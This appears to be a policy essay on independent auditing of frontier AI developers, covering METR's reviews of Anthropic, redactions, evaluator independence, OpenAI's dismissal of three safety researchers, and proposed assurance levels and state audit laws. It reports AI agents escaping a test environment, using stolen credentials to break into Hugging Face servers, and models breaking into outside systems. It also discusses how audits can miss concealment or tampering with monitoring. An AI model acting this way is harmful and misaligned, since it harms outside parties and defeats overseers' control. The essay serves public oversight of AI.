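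In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, together with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had access to far more information than for its October review, but readers could see less of what it relied on.

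| | Misalignment review, October | Automated research, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal report | The private report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Could veto publication or redact anything | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted from METR's text | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
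| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low, but the models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. This warns readers, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

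Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should be able to see enough evidence to make the difficult judgments themselves. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. On this view, publishing the evidence would let competitors copy good safety practices. It would also bring in scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees do from moving fast. Finally, it would allow "evaluation of the evaluators", because a company would find it harder to use a friendly reviewer if anyone could see that the reviewer's work was poor.

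Cotra accepts that some evidence has to stay private. METR's August report on an incident at OpenAI described its methods but omitted its prompts and code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came close to the ideal in one respect, because nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Looking inside a company therefore doesn't inevitably lead to redactions like those in November, though METR may have needed more sensitive information then to answer a question about the speed of research.

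### Independence and access

On October 15, five days before the misalignment review came out, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators access similar to an employee's and lets them report their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received this access, along with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The misalignment review predates these terms.

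In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with people from AI labs. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

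Gyges is right about authority. METR is a nonprofit, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But a team that works on Anthropic's hardware with Anthropic's permission plainly depends on it for access. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism, even if it isn't paid. The harsh wording of the October review is some evidence that METR did not soften its criticism, and a reputation for candor is probably the main thing that would make its approval valuable.

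METR has been useful despite its lack of authority, because preparing evidence for it exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test records that found three cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic found a fourth while assembling records to share with METR, in a set that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

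METR's reviews can also lead a company to revise its argument. In May METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, with an account of the differences. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as the updated version described. Readers could compare METR's view before and after the company responded, which makes undue influence easier to spot.

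### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. At the start of October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

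*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job, and was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and it urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

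OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. In an earlier statement, it accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was.

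Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company that gives evaluators access needs rules about confidential material, since without them it would probably offer less access. But employees will say less if they can lose their jobs over how they talk to an evaluator and don't know what they're allowed to say. The evaluator's report might then look as thorough as before, even though the interviews were more guarded. Written rules on what staff may share, agreed with the evaluator in advance, would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

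### Michael Power's objection to audits

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave a more general reason for doubting outside reviews. Auditing had spread rapidly through British public services, and Power argued that auditors often checked a hospital's or school's own system for controlling quality instead of inspecting the work itself. Checking the system took less time and less knowledge of medicine or teaching. The organization would learn to produce records that auditors could check. The results reassured outsiders but might reveal little about the patients or pupils. When an audit failed to catch a problem, people usually asked for more auditing.

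Power also pointed out that auditing still requires trust, because people who no longer trust a doctor's account of the doctor's own work must trust the auditor instead. Porter's officials used numbers to respond to distrust, and an audit can serve the same purpose without producing a number.

METR's October review fits part of this description. The reviewers examined Anthropic's account of its models and safeguards, not the models and safeguards themselves. But they offered little comfort. They wrote that the report was far from adequate, which an auditor who only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to say. Readers are more likely to create that comfort themselves, by remembering that METR agreed the risk was low and forgetting its reasons.

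Cotra makes a related objection to AI auditing. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too general to verify or disprove cleanly, and scientists have no settled methods for testing them. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and produce new evidence. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was of this kind, because it started from what the agents had done instead of from the company's description of its controls.

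### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels depend on how much auditors can see and how little they have to take on the company's word. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so some of the people proposing these audits might also carry them out.

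| Level | Access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months of testing the model from outside, with some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of access to internal records, safety cases and staff, and to models without their safeguards | Carelessness and selective reporting of tests | Problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
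| AAL-3 | Years of access to all models, decisions and safety-related messages | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with hardware inspections and surprise visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

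Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by mid-year. They thought the two highest levels would take until at least 2027 and require substantial investment. By these definitions, METR's misalignment review would not reach even AAL-1 on its own, because it included no testing of the models. The closer access that Anthropic announced is more like AAL-2.

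The gaps at AAL-2 matter because auditors can check only a sample. Suppose a company ran 200 internal tests and misreported five. An auditor who repeats 20 of them, chosen at random, will miss all five misreported tests with probability

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) ≈ 0.59

The auditor would have to repeat 100 tests to reduce this to about 3 percent. If the company can influence which tests the auditor repeats, the auditor may find nothing even with a large sample.

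A level describes the audit and does not grade the company. Auditors could find a model dangerous at AAL-2 or find no problem at AAL-1. This makes the levels more useful than a safety score, because readers can use them to judge how much to discount a favorable verdict, while experts still reach the verdict. But buyers and officials may treat the label itself as a mark of safety. A company could then advertise an AAL-2 audit much as it advertises a benchmark score, without mentioning what the auditors concluded.

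Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and several of their proposals should help prevent it. Auditors could choose their own measures and widen an investigation when something looked wrong. Their findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

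Power's objection still applies to some of what auditors would report. In one sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditors confirm that they reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its own procedure for releasing a model. Both statements could be true of a dangerous model if the tests were poor and the procedure lax. The proposed "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw accreditation, might catch careless work, but it would be one step further from the models. Requiring every audit to include some direct investigation of the company's weakest claim would do more to answer Power's objection than adding another supervisor.

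### Audit rules in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law to do so. The requirement answers part of Gyges's complaint, since a developer that dislikes an audit cannot simply stop having them. But it doesn't guarantee that the audits will be thorough. If developers can choose among auditors, they will have reason to prefer one who asks for little access.

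California relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the approach behind the state's SB 53. Under the law, companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because they hold most of the expertise, and government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence that later rules can use, since legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed.

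The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on that last subject. Officials may need to see such evidence even when the public can't, or they will be verifying a company's claims from the same incomplete account as everyone else.

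Finding verifiers may be harder than writing the law. By the time Carnegie published the report in November, one of its authors had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.
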